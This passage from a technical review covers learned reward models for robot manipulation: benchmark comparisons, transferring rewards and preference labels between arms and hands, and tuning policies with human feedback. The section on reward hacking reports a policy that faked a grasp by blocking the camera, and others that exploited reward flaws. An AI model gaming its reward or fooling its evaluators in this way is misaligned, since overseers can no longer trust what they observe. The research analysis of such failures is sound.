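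An outside comparison found much smaller benefits than the developers' own tests. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tuned the same policy on simulated tasks with several reward models, using the same algorithm each time. Before tuning, the policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Tuning with Robometer raised this to 57.4%, while tuning with the larger RoboReward model lowered it to 53.4%. The policy reached 58.9% with the paper's own progress model and 60.7% with the simulator's true reward.

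These differences are too small to rank the models. Each result comes from a single training run, and the starting policy's rate varied by about three points between evaluations. Even the true reward added only five points, so the learned rewards had little room to help. The large gains on the Franka and WidowX arms came from policies that had started at 20% or below.

Tests on recordings can be misleading, as Wu and colleagues' own model shows. They trained it to predict how far through a video a frame comes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average error on new frames was 0.30. If those frames were spread evenly over the videos, as in the training data, always answering 0.5 would have given a smaller error of 0.27. Yet this model produced the best policy of all the learned rewards. In a separate test on attempts at the tasks themselves, it ordered pairs correctly 80% to 93% of the time,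 so it was probably much better at judging these tasks than the first test suggests.

### Long tasks

Lee and colleagues trained and tested RoboReward on short tasks and left longer ones to future work. Robometer uses only eight frames, so it could miss a brief but important event between them. In an attempt of 472 steps, evenly spaced frames would be about 67 steps apart. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lose track of key events in very long tasks. Robometer also has no data on contact forces, so it can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

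The wording of the instruction matters more as tasks get longer. In one example, a robot made coffee by inserting a pod, closing the lid and placing the cup. With the instruction "Make coffee", the predicted progress stalled and sometimes fell, although the robot was doing the task correctly. With a detailed instruction, the predicted progress rose steadily. For the corn task, the researchers instead split the job into two stages and used Robometer to determine when the robot could move on. This works only if the model detects success reliably, because a false success in the first stage starts the second too early.

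*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) offers independent evidence of the problem. The policies practised in a learned simulator, a network that predicts the video that a robot's actions would produce. The reward came either from Robometer or from Qwen3-VL without any robot training. On three sets of tasks that took about 160 to 210 steps, the policies trained with Robometer's reward did four or five percentage points better. On the set that took 472 steps on average, Robometer raised the success rate from 20.2% to only 22.0%, while plain Qwen3-VL raised it to 30.8%. Robometer's training data had included demonstrations of these long tasks. The results on them were almost the same with a second version of the simulator.

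## Using a learned reward on a different arm or hand

Robometer and RoboReward were trained on recordings of many robots, but a group that fits a reward to its own comparisons usually has recordings of only one. If the group later wants to use the reward on another robot, it will have to retrain the policy, because the policy's actions fit only the old robot. It may not have to retrain the reward, since a good reward for placing a plate depends on where the plate ends up and how gently it lands, whichever arm carries it.

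Whether the old reward still works depends on its inputs and on how the two robots differ.

| What changes | Reward that reads images | Reward that reads joints and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the arm | May fail if the model relies on the arm's shape or colour | No effect |
| Number or order of joints | Matters only if the arm looks different | Cannot run, or misreads its inputs |
| Meaning of an action (a joint angle, say, or a gripper position) | No effect | Misreads its inputs |
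| Dynamics, such as weight and motor strength | Has to score unfamiliar speeds and wobbles | The same command now produces a different movement |
| What the body can do | Good attempts may look unlike any that raters judged | Good attempts may have joint values unlike any that raters judged |

A change in what the robot can do is easy to overlook because the reward model still produces scores. If the old arm could carry only one plate at a time, no rater judged an attempt with two, so the model's score for such an attempt is an extrapolation.

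### From a Franka arm to a Kuka arm

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL, their method of tuning an image encoder on rankings, on a different arm. They trained the encoder on videos of a simulated Franka arm, then used the resulting reward for a simulated Kuka arm without any new rankings. The task was again to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time.

On 100 videos of the Kuka, RAPL's reward had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the true reward, down from 0.59 on the Franka. The standard reward network's correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.31. Both fell by about a fifth, so RAPL did better on the Kuka because it was already better on the Franka, not because it transferred better. Four encoders that had not learned from rankings had correlations between −0.14 and 0.12.

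The Kuka policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about as often as those trained on the true reward, while those trained on the other learned rewards almost never succeeded. In attention maps, RAPL's encoder attended less to the arm than the standard network did, as it had on the Franka, which may explain the difference. In the published example, the program compares a Kuka rollout with an expert video of a Franka, which can work only if the choice of arm has little effect on the embeddings.

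In a simpler two-dimensional test, Tian and colleagues learned the grouping reward from videos of a short stick, which has trouble keeping objects together and succeeded about 60% of the time. A longer, more capable stick trained on the same reward succeeded about 80% of the time. The reward had evidently captured the goal rather than the short stick's clumsy way of reaching it.

These results come from simulated raters and a preference about objects. A preference about the arm itself, such as keeping the elbow low near people, would probably be harder to transfer, because the encoder would have to represent the elbow, which looks different on different arms.

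### Learning from several bodies at once

A reward model can also learn from several bodies before it scores a new one. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) tried this in the same two-dimensional world, with the task of pushing three blocks into a goal zone. The reward models learned from 200 recordings each of a short stick, a long stick and a gripper, and the researchers then used the rewards to train a medium stick. The recordings came from good policies with varying amounts of random movement, so many of the attempts failed.

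They started from XIRL, an earlier method that needs no raters. It trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to matching stages of different videos. The reward increases as the embedding of the current image gets closer to the average embedding of the goal. XIRL led to the best policies in the experiment when it learned only from successful recordings, better even than policies trained on the true reward. When it learned from the mixed recordings, the policy did not get any block near the goal. The researchers suspect that XIRL had aligned the ends of failed attempts with the ends of successful ones, so failures also earned a high reward.

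A simulated rater's judgements solved much of this problem.

| Reward | Judgements | Pairs in the right order, medium stick | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | None | 84% | Best |
| XIRL, mixed recordings | None | 75% | Worst |
| Bradley-Terry model, mixed recordings | 5,000 comparisons | 85% | Good |
| XIRL within groups of similar quality | About 600 ratings | 71% | Nearly as good |
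| Encoder tuned on rankings | Up to 128,000 rankings of three | 67% | Poor |

As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, a reward's accuracy on recordings was a poor predictor of how well its policy performed. XIRL on the mixed recordings ordered more pairs correctly than the grouped version did, but its policy was far worse. The Bradley-Terry reward was the most accurate, but its policy pushed as many blocks as it could at once and had little incentive to return for the third.

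The poor result for rankings may not contradict Tian and colleagues' success, because the methods differ. Mattson and colleagues replaced optimal transport with a simple distance and rewarded closeness to the goal instead of similarity to an expert video. They suspect that either the simple distance or the mixed recordings caused the failure.

Comparing different bodies also risks causal confusion. If the long stick succeeded more often than the others, a reward model could learn to favour long sticks. Mattson and colleagues balanced their recordings by the number of blocks in the goal zone, which should prevent this. They also had the simulated rater compare the average reward per step, because the long stick had less time for the task. People comparing a fast robot with a slow one would need similar instructions, or they might favour the fast robot just because its motors are faster.

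### General reward models on other robots

The benchmark *RoboValue* (October 2026) tests reward models that take video and instructions as input. In simulation, it replaces a pair of ARX arms with a pair of UR5e arms. On real hardware, it replaces an AgiBot Genie02 robot with a pair of ARX arms. Each score below is the average of the simulated and real results, so it doesn't show the effect of either swap alone.

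Four of its measures are particularly useful here:

- *Success accuracy* is how often a successful attempt gets a higher final score than a failed attempt at the same task.
- *Memory correlation* is the rank correlation between score and time in long tasks where the robot returns to situations that look alike. A model that used only the current image would give the same score on each visit.
- *Instruction accuracy* is how often a successful video earns a larger rise in score under its own instruction than under each of four altered ones, which change the object, action, placement or a constraint.
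- *Failure error* is the time between the start of a mistake and the start of the largest drop in score, as a percentage of the video's length. Lower is better.

The table shows each score on the standard robots and then on the replacements, with correlations multiplied by 100. Flora, ProcVLM and Robo-Dopamine are other reward models. ProcVLM and Robo-Dopamine had one demonstration of each task, recorded on the standard robot.

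| Model | Success accuracy | Memory correlation | Instruction accuracy | Failure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90 → 92 | 91 → 82 | 70 → 68 | 25 → 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 → 90 | 90 → 78 | 47 → 38 | 30 → 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89 → 89 | 52 → 40 | 50 → 47 | 35 → 31 |
| Robometer | 81 → 85 | 2 → −8 | 29 → 29 | 30 → 35 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 31 → 32 | 82 → 82 | 13 → 11 | 32 → 37 |
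| ProcVLM, one demonstration | 83 → 84 | 24 → 15 | 51 → 45 | 32 → 32 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, one demonstration | 86 → 87 | 19 → −4 | 1 → 3 | 28 → 27 |

(RoboReward's low success accuracy partly reflects its five-point scale, because the benchmark counts a tie as a mistake.)

Changing the robot did little harm to the models' ability to distinguish success from failure, and success accuracy rose in 18 of the benchmark's 24 sets of results. A new robot shouldn't make the judgement easier, so the recordings of the replacement robots probably contained more obvious failures. This makes small changes in the table hard to interpret. The models' ability to track what the robot had already done seems to transfer less well. Memory correlation fell by 9 to 12 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora and Gemini 4 Argon, the three models with the highest success accuracy on the standard robots.

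In 22 of the 24 sets of results, success accuracy was lower when the benchmark changed the scene (background, lighting and clutter) than when it changed the robot. ProcVLM, for example, scored 72 in the new scenes and 84 on the new robots. But most of these models had trained on many kinds of robot, so the new ones may not have differed much from those in the training data. A reward model trained on a single arm could lose much more accuracy on a new robot.

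### Reusing labels instead of the reward

A reward that takes joint and action data as input can't rely on a camera view shared between robots. One workaround is to train a new reward on the human feedback collected for the old task.

Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning (2023) does this by *meta-learning*. Training looks for starting weights, ψ, from which a reward network can quickly learn any of several old tasks. One training step on task k gives the weights

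ψₖ = ψ − α∇Lₖ(ψ),

where Lₖ is the loss on that task's comparisons and α is the step size. Meta-learning chooses ψ so that the loss after this step is low on average over the tasks. A new task then needs fewer comparisons, but it still needs some, and the old tasks need a lot. Published accounts of how many differ widely. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, put the number at 1.5 million, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, put it at roughly ten thousand over ten tasks.

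PEARL needs no labels for the new task. It matches unlabelled trajectories from the new task to labelled ones from an old task, then copies the labels across. To match them, it uses the *Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, which compares only distances within each task. RAPL's form of optimal transport won't work here because it needs a distance between a frame in one video and a frame in the other, and there is no obvious distance between opening a drawer and pressing a button. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gromov-Wasserstein distance as the version of optimal transport for spaces that differ.

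If x₁, x₂, … are the old trajectories and y₁, y₂, … the new ones, PEARL looks for the matching T that minimises

Σ |d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yⱼ, yₗ)|² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of old and new trajectories. Tᵢⱼ is large if xᵢ and yⱼ have similar places among their neighbours. To label a new pair, the program multiplies the strengths of the two matches. Suppose new attempt A matches a good old attempt with a strength of 0.8 and a bad one with 0.2, while B matches them with 0.3 and 0.7. The evidence that A is better is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the evidence that B is better is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so A gets the label.

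The weakness is that distances between attempts don't show which attempts are good. Suppose the old task has two similar successes and one very different failure, while the new task has two similar failures and one very different success. The matching will pair successes with failures and reverse the labels. The method therefore relies on good and bad attempts forming similar patterns in both tasks.

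In ten transfers between simulated tasks, 74.9% of the labels were correct on average, ranging from 63% to 87%. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each reward, which makes it less sensitive to individual bad labels. Policies trained with this model succeeded 78.1% of the time. Policies trained with an ordinary Preference Transformer succeeded 71.2% of the time when it learned from the same labels and 83.8% when it learned from true labels for the new task.

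These transfers were between tasks, not robots. PEARL allows the two tasks to have different sets of state measurements, but Liu and colleagues say it relies on both having the same action space. It therefore isn't suitable for transferring labels from a seven-joint arm to a hand with 20 motors.

### Matching differences between attempts

PrefO2O (October 2026) tries to remove this restriction by matching comparisons instead of single trajectories. The difference between a direct reach and a wandering one is much the same for a drawer as for a cube. If the program can represent that difference without reference to the drawer or the arm, a judgement about one pair of reaches may apply to the other.

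The method first learns from 100 human comparisons for each old task:

1. A small network called an adapter converts each step's state and action into a list of fixed length. Each task has its own adapter, so two tasks can involve robots with different numbers of joints.
2. Layers shared by all the tasks process these lists, average them over the segment and output a summary, z.
3. For each comparison, the program calculates Δz = z(A) − z(B). Another network compresses this difference into a code, e, and learns to reconstruct Δz from it. Training also makes the codes from different tasks have similar averages and spreads, and keeps enough information in e to predict the rater's answer.
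4. A reward model learns to score z using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The robot then practises the new task without any human labels. The program computes codes for pairs of its attempts and matches them to the old codes, again using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The matched comparisons vote on the label, and each vote counts in proportion to the strength of the match. The label's weight in training is

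w = (winning share of the vote) × e^(−D/D̄),

where D is the error in reconstructing the new difference and D̄ is the average error for the old ones. A large D suggests that the two attempts differ in a way that the old comparisons didn't cover. If 80% of the vote goes to A and D is half the average, the weight is 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.49. If D is three times the average, the weight is only 0.04.

These weighted labels update the reward model, which then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The shared layers keep adapting to the new task, but the compression network stays fixed so the old codes remain a stable reference. Unfamiliar pairs make up 20% of each batch at first, and their share grows as training continues.

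### How well PrefO2O transfers

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated manipulation tasks, five from the Meta-World collection and two from Robosuite. To change the robot, they used labels from one collection for tasks in the other. Performance was 5 to 15 percentage points lower than with labels from the same collection. In many cases, the policies still matched or outperformed those trained on true labels or true rewards for the new task.

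This is an impressive result for 200 to 300 human comparisons, none of them about the new task. The few-shot method did poorly even with the same labels plus 100 for the new task. But changing the collection also changed the tasks and the number of labels, so the 5 to 15 points don't measure the effect of the robot alone.

Wang and colleagues report that when the embodiment changed, label accuracy fell to a small fraction of its earlier level for both PEARL and RL-VLM-F. The drop makes sense for PEARL, since the researchers had to fill its missing inputs with zeros. The drop for RL-VLM-F is puzzling, because that method has a vision-language model label images from the new task and uses nothing from the old ones, so changing the source of the old labels should have had no effect on it.

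The paper also leaves open how the method gets started on a new robot. If the number of states and actions matches an old task, the program can reuse that task's adapter. Otherwise the adapter starts with random weights, so the first codes mean very little, yet the program uses them to choose the labels that train the adapter. The researchers tested the method with parts removed, which might have shown how it overcomes this, but they used only labels from the same collection.

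Like PEARL's matching, this one can't detect when A and B have been swapped in every new pair. If swapping A and B turns a code into its mirror image, then swapping every new pair leaves all the distances between codes unchanged, so the labels would stay the same even though every correct answer had reversed. Some unevenness in the data presumably determines the direction in practice, but the paper doesn't identify it.

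The codes seem to represent something that different tasks share. In attempts whose codes lay further along the direction from rejected to preferred, the gripper made more progress towards the object, took a more direct path and moved more smoothly. The link was strongest for progress and weakest for smoothness. The tests scored the new labels and policies against the benchmark's own rewards, not people's opinions. They therefore show that human labels on old tasks help a robot complete a new one, but not that a preference for gentle or tidy movement carries over.

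Finally, the researchers took policies trained in simulation and ran them on a real Kinova Jaco arm. The arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and put an object in a container in 6 of 10. With policies trained with PEARL, it stacked cubes in 2 trials and put the object in the container in 1. The difference is too large to be luck, although these trials mainly test transfer from simulation to a real arm.

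### Asking questions with the new arm in mind

If people know in advance which robot will use the reward, they can choose their questions with that robot in mind. Ellis and colleagues simulated collecting comparisons on a Sawyer arm to learn a reward for a Jaco arm. The task was to feed a patient, and the reward was higher the closer the spoon came to a position that the program wasn't given.

Ellis and colleagues' program chooses questions so that the remaining hypotheses will agree as much as possible when applied to the robot that will use the reward, whereas the usual method chooses the question that reveals most about the unknown position. For example, the program can measure agreement by checking whether two hypotheses rank a set of Jaco movements in the same way. If two possible spoon positions lead to the same ranking, the program doesn't use a question to tell them apart.

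With 20 different spoon positions and a simulated rater who was right about 95% of the time, this method learned rewards that agreed better with the true reward on all three measures. The researchers didn't train policies on these rewards. The test also avoids the hardest part of changing robots, because a point in space means the same thing for both arms.

### From one hand to another

Joint angles don't have this advantage. Ding and colleagues' human-likeness reward reads only one Shadow Hand's joint angles and motor commands over eight steps, 352 numbers in all, so the same network can score either hand of a pair or a hand working alone. The two hands need only use matching conventions, with a positive angle bending a finger inwards on each.

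This arrangement doesn't work with a different make of hand. The four-fingered Allegro Hand has 16 joints with a motor each, so the same layout would produce (16 + 16) × 8 = 256 numbers, a size the network can't accept. Filling the gaps with zeros would let the network run, but zero is also a real joint angle, so the model would score the Allegro as if it had a little finger that never moved.

The LEAP Hand, a low-cost design, also has 16 joints and 16 motors. A reward trained on the Allegro would therefore accept the LEAP Hand's 256 numbers without an error message. But the two hands' joints are arranged differently, so the same numbers describe different poses. An engineer could easily miss this mismatch because the scores would still look plausible.

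To reuse the Shadow Hand reward, an engineer would need a mapping, m, that converts each eight-step window of the new hand's movement into a Shadow Hand window:

R_new(x) = R_Shadow(m(x)).

The mapping works if, when people prefer one movement of the new hand to another, the reward also scores the converted version of that movement higher.

The mapping from the new hand to the one the reward was trained on has to preserve the relations between the fingers. Raters probably notice crossed fingers, odd gaps and whether the thumb faces the fingertips. Copying joint angles doesn't preserve these if the fingers have different lengths or the thumb sits elsewhere. Matching fingertip positions preserves the gaps but may produce strange joint angles. For a four-fingered hand, the mapping also has to add a little finger, perhaps by copying the one next to it.

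If the new hand records its position twice as often, the program must also skip every other step, or every movement will seem to run at half speed. The motor commands are harder to convert because their effect depends on the motors. A simulator could compute which commands would make a Shadow Hand follow the converted movement. It might be simpler to retrain the reward on joint angles alone, using the comparisons that Ding and colleagues already collected.

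The mapping must also keep bad movements distinct from good ones. Suppose the new hand can bend a finger further backwards than the Shadow Hand can. A mapping that chooses the nearest possible Shadow pose will map all such movements to a nearly straight finger. The policy could then bend the fingers backwards without losing any reward, however unnatural it looked.

Computing the reward from camera images would avoid the problem of matching joints, but different hands would look different in those images. RAPL's reward transferred between arms because its encoder mostly left out information about the arm. A human-likeness reward needs information about the hand because raters are judging the fingers.

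Describing movement in terms that apply to any hand may be more promising. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, did something similar for people's preferences about the order of assembly steps. They described each step by features such as physical effort, mental effort and whether it needed the same tool as the step before. They learned how much each feature mattered to a person from a short practice task, then used the same weights to predict what that person would do when building a model aeroplane. For hands, the features could include fingertip gaps, palm direction and jerkiness. Zhang and colleagues' hand-written rewards already use some of these on several makes of hand, and comparisons could supply the weights. However, an engineer must again choose the features, as in the Cornell group's early work.

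None of the hand studies by Ding, Yu, Zhu, Zhang and their colleagues transferred a reward learned from human feedback from one make of hand to another. Yu and colleagues used both a Shadow Hand and an Allegro Hand, but in separate experiments. It is therefore unknown whether Ding and colleagues' reward would help an Allegro or a LEAP Hand. Even a perfect mapping between the hands couldn't guarantee that it would, because people may judge a bulky four-fingered hand by different standards than one that looks like their own.

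As a first test of the converted reward, raters could compare 300 pairs of videos of the second hand, which would take 50 to 100 minutes at the pace of Ding and colleagues' raters. If the reward predicted these comparisons no better than chance, there would be little point in training a policy on it.

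## Tuning a policy by reinforcement learning on the learned reward

A reward model that predicts people's comparisons well is only useful if a policy can learn from it. But as the policy changes, the reward model soon has to score movements that no rater has judged. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by training the policy and the reward model at the same time, and most later methods are variations on theirs.

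### Training the policy and the reward model together

Their system runs three processes at once, so the policy keeps training while a rater watches clips. The first process runs the policy in a simulator and improves it using the current reward model. The second picks pairs of clips from the rollouts and sends them to the rater. The third refits the reward model to the rater's answers so far and passes the new version back to the first.

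Raters do much of their work early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, to give the reward model initial training data. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after two million time steps.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks. Most involved walking or balancing, and only one used an arm, which had to move its tip to a target. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. At three to five seconds per comparison, this took about an hour at most. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for movements that usually lead to reward. But each task had only one training run with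 human comparisons, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for the arm task.

The best-known result is a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy needed about 70 hours of simulated practice. A real robot would need about three days of non-stop practice, plus time for resets and repairs.

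### Rescoring old experience

Christiano and colleagues used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the latest rollouts and then discard them. An *off-policy* algorithm stores every step in a *replay buffer* and reuses it many times. It learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

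where r is the stored reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the current policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. The network that learns Q is called the *critic*.

Stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.6 for holding a plate just above the table. Raters have since marked this down, and the current model gives −0.2. The replay buffer may still contain thousands of steps with a reward of 0.6, so the critic learns from a mixture of old and new rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because they handle a changing reward better.

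*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescores the whole replay buffer whenever the reward model changes. New comparisons change a movement's estimated reward, but not what happened when the robot made it. The recorded states and actions therefore stay valid, and the robot doesn't have to repeat the movements.

PEBBLE also starts with an exploration period in which the robot earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This gives raters more varied clips to compare than random actions would. Once the learned reward model has rescored these early steps, the policy can learn the task from them too.

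On six simulated arm tasks, PEBBLE did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. It also outperformed an updated version of Christiano's method that had at least a comparable number of labels. However, a program answered the comparisons, and the budget ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons per task. A person taking three to five seconds per comparison would need two to three and a half hours for the smallest budget and 42 to 69 hours for the largest.

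The researchers isolated the effect of rescoring only on a simulated four-legged robot, where it helped a lot. They didn't use a real arm, so the saving in robot time is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Rescoring would take much more computation with a reward model like Robometer, which has billions of parameters and processes video.

### The grasp that only looked real

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

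The reward model in this case may have predicted the raters' answers well, since the raters were fooled. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. Reward hacking can also happen when the raters see clearly but the reward model is wrong. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a policy can reach unfamiliar states and exploit misleading correlations in the reward. The arm that learned to fold up and spin in Tien and colleagues' experiments is an example, since anyone who watched it would have marked it down.

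An engineer can tell these problems apart by showing raters the rollouts with the highest scores. If the raters dislike them, the reward model is wrong, and their answers can help correct it. If they approve but a second camera shows an empty gripper, the raters need a better view. Some faults, such as large joint torques, don't show up on any camera, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for them from their benchmark rewards.

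### What keeps the learned reward honest

Christiano and colleagues found that policies did poorly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In the video game Pong, for example, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons during training can correct such behaviour as it appears.

The evidence from manipulation is more mixed. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, 50 rounds of new comparisons didn't repair the rewards. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had better results in *PrefPI*, where a real WidowX arm moved a cube to a plate. In each of three rounds, they recorded 50 rollouts and selected the ones that lifted the cube highest. The average maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and the success rate mostly stayed above 90%. This shows that fresh feedback can move a policy well beyond its original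 behaviour, but it provides little evidence about reward hacking, because the method has no reward model to hack and height is easy to judge.

Rho and colleagues also tested FDPP, which fits a reward model to comparisons and then tunes a diffusion policy by reinforcement learning. Both FDPP and PrefPI received fresh feedback in every round. In simulation, FDPP did better on one task, in which the arm had to take a detour, and PrefPI did better on the other two. FDPP needed about twice as much practice as PrefPI.

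PEBBLE, like Christiano's system, averages the scores of three reward networks and can use their disagreement to choose which pairs of clips people compare next. Choosing uncertain pairs generally worked better than choosing random ones on PEBBLE's harder arm tasks, but worse on some of Christiano's tasks.

Neither paper shows that an ensemble prevents reward hacking in manipulation. If every gentle landing in the data came with a bent elbow, all three networks could learn to reward the bent elbow, and their outputs would agree.

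**A penalty for leaving the starting policy.** Ding and colleagues' second tuning formula included such a penalty, with β as its weight and π₀ as the starting policy. The idea is to keep the policy close to behaviour that the reward model can judge. In theory, the best policy under this penalty produces each rollout τ in proportion to

π₀(τ) · e^(R(τ)/β).

Suppose a starting policy opens the right drawer 17% of the time, opens the wrong one 14% of the time, and otherwise fails. These are roughly the rates in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments. If the reward model gives these outcomes made-up scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the formula predicts the following:

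| Penalty | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Strong (β = 2) | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| Medium (β = 0.5) | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| Weak (β = 0.1) | 75% | 23% | 2% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common in every case because it scores far better than most failures. A stronger penalty slows this, but it also slows the growth in successes. Distance from the starting policy is a poor warning sign, because in the real experiments, policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that didn't cause the problem.

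The same formula suggests a check that an engineer can run before training, which is to score rollouts from the starting policy and look for failures that score higher than the rollouts they would replace. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would cause trouble in a stacking task. In that arrangement, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, while in the other two the share didn't rise. The check was right in all nine studies in which they used it. But someone has to sort the failures by type first, which is easy in a simulator and slower on a real robot.

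Of these remedies, a separate reward for completing the task has the best support in manipulation. Without one, Ding and colleagues' robot hands largely stopped doing their tasks. In the drawer experiments, training on the simulator's completion signal increased success with little or no increase in wrong-drawer failures. However, a task reward protects only the behavior it measures, and a real robot also needs a way to detect that the task is complete.

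### Learning on a real arm

One solution is to train a small network to recognise success and have a person supervise the robot's practice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that works this way, from the University of California, Berkeley (a separate group from the one that ran the drawer experiments). HIL-SERL uses no comparisons, but two methods from 2026 that do learn preferences build on it.

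Training for a new task has three stages:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart, usually with over 95% accuracy. The policy then earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for using the gripper in some tasks.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
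3. The robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when something goes wrong. Each training batch is half demonstrations and takeovers and half experience from practice.

The researchers tested HIL-SERL on 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The final policies succeeded in all 100 trials of every task. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took six hours. Imitation policies, in most cases trained with the same amount of human help, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. The HIL-SERL policies were also 1.8 times as fast on average, since discounting makes an earlier success worth more.

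Takeovers mattered most for the precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan. The reward measures only whether the robot succeeds, so people influence how it moves only through their demonstrations and takeovers.

An operator who takes over also evidently prefers their own action to the one the policy was about to take. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) builds preference pairs from the robot's behaviour before and after a correction. Pairs from after the correction were particularly good for inferring the operator's goal, and pairs from before it were good for predicting when they would step in.

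### Learning preferences from takeovers

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep HIL-SERL's success reward and use takeovers to guide the policy directly. At each step of a takeover, the program stores the operator's action, a⁺, and the action that the policy proposed, a⁻. It then trains the policy's action, a, to reduce

g(s) · (|a − a⁺| − |a − a⁻|),

which moves it towards the operator's choice and away from the rejected one. The *gate*, g(s), is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much this matters in state s. In states with takeovers, its target is the logistic function of Q(s, a⁺) minus Q(s, a), so the guidance weakens as the policy's own actions improve. In states from ordinary practice, training pushes the gate towards 0.

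A success earns a reward of only 1, so the two Q values should rarely differ by more than about 1. This keeps the gate's target between roughly 0.27 and 0.73 during takeovers, so the operator's preference gets partial weight.

The researchers tested the method on a Franka arm. The table also includes SILRI, an earlier method that trains the policy partly to imitate the operator's corrections.

| Task (success rate without help) | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
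|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL's clearest advantage was on the ball-pushing task. On the sandbag task it was almost level with SILRI, but it coped better with rough corrections. When operators moved the arm to a safe area instead of back towards a good path, OHP-RL's success rate fell to 52% and SILRI's to 30%. Mo and colleagues don't state how many hours of robot time the training took.

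The bell task shows how takeovers can teach a way of moving. The robot should press the bell from above, because a push from the side can tip it over. Policies trained without the preferences often moved sideways near the bell, while those trained with them came down more directly. But the preferences weren't enough on their own, since success on this task fell from 100% to 34% without reinforcement learning on the success reward.

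Success was 76% with the gate fixed at 0.5. Training the gate towards 0.5 during takeovers and towards 0 in ordinary practice brought success back to 100%, although the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. The gate therefore seems to help mostly by limiting where the guidance applies, and less by comparing Q values.

### Correcting the credit for a rescued attempt

Takeovers can also distort the critic's estimates. When an operator rescues a failing attempt, the success reward also credits the policy's mistake. The Berkeley group warned that frequent long rescues can make the estimates too high, especially early in training.

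The method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, called PACT, tries to remove this undeserved credit. A small network learns to estimate task progress from 20 demonstrations. After a rescued attempt, the program looks for a stretch before the takeover in which estimated progress fell. It then compares the critic's values for the policy's action and the operator's action at the moment of the takeover:

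A = max(Q(policy's action) − Q(operator's action), 0).

If the critic rates the policy's action at 0.7 and the operator's at 0.5, its ratings contradict the operator's preference and A is 0.2. The program then lowers the critic's targets over the bad stretch, by the full 0.2 at the end, 0.04 in the middle and 0.01 at the start. If the critic already rates the operator's action higher, A is 0 and the targets stay the same. The policy also learns directly to move towards the operator's action and away from its own.

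The researchers compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a Galaxea A1X arm:

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success | HIL-SERL training | PACT training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 23 min | 21 min |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 52 min | 30 min |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 75 min | 47 min |
| Put an aubergine on a plate | 55% | 70% | 111 min | 95 min |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 143 min | 122 min |
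| Average | 58% | 82.5% | 81 min | 63 min |

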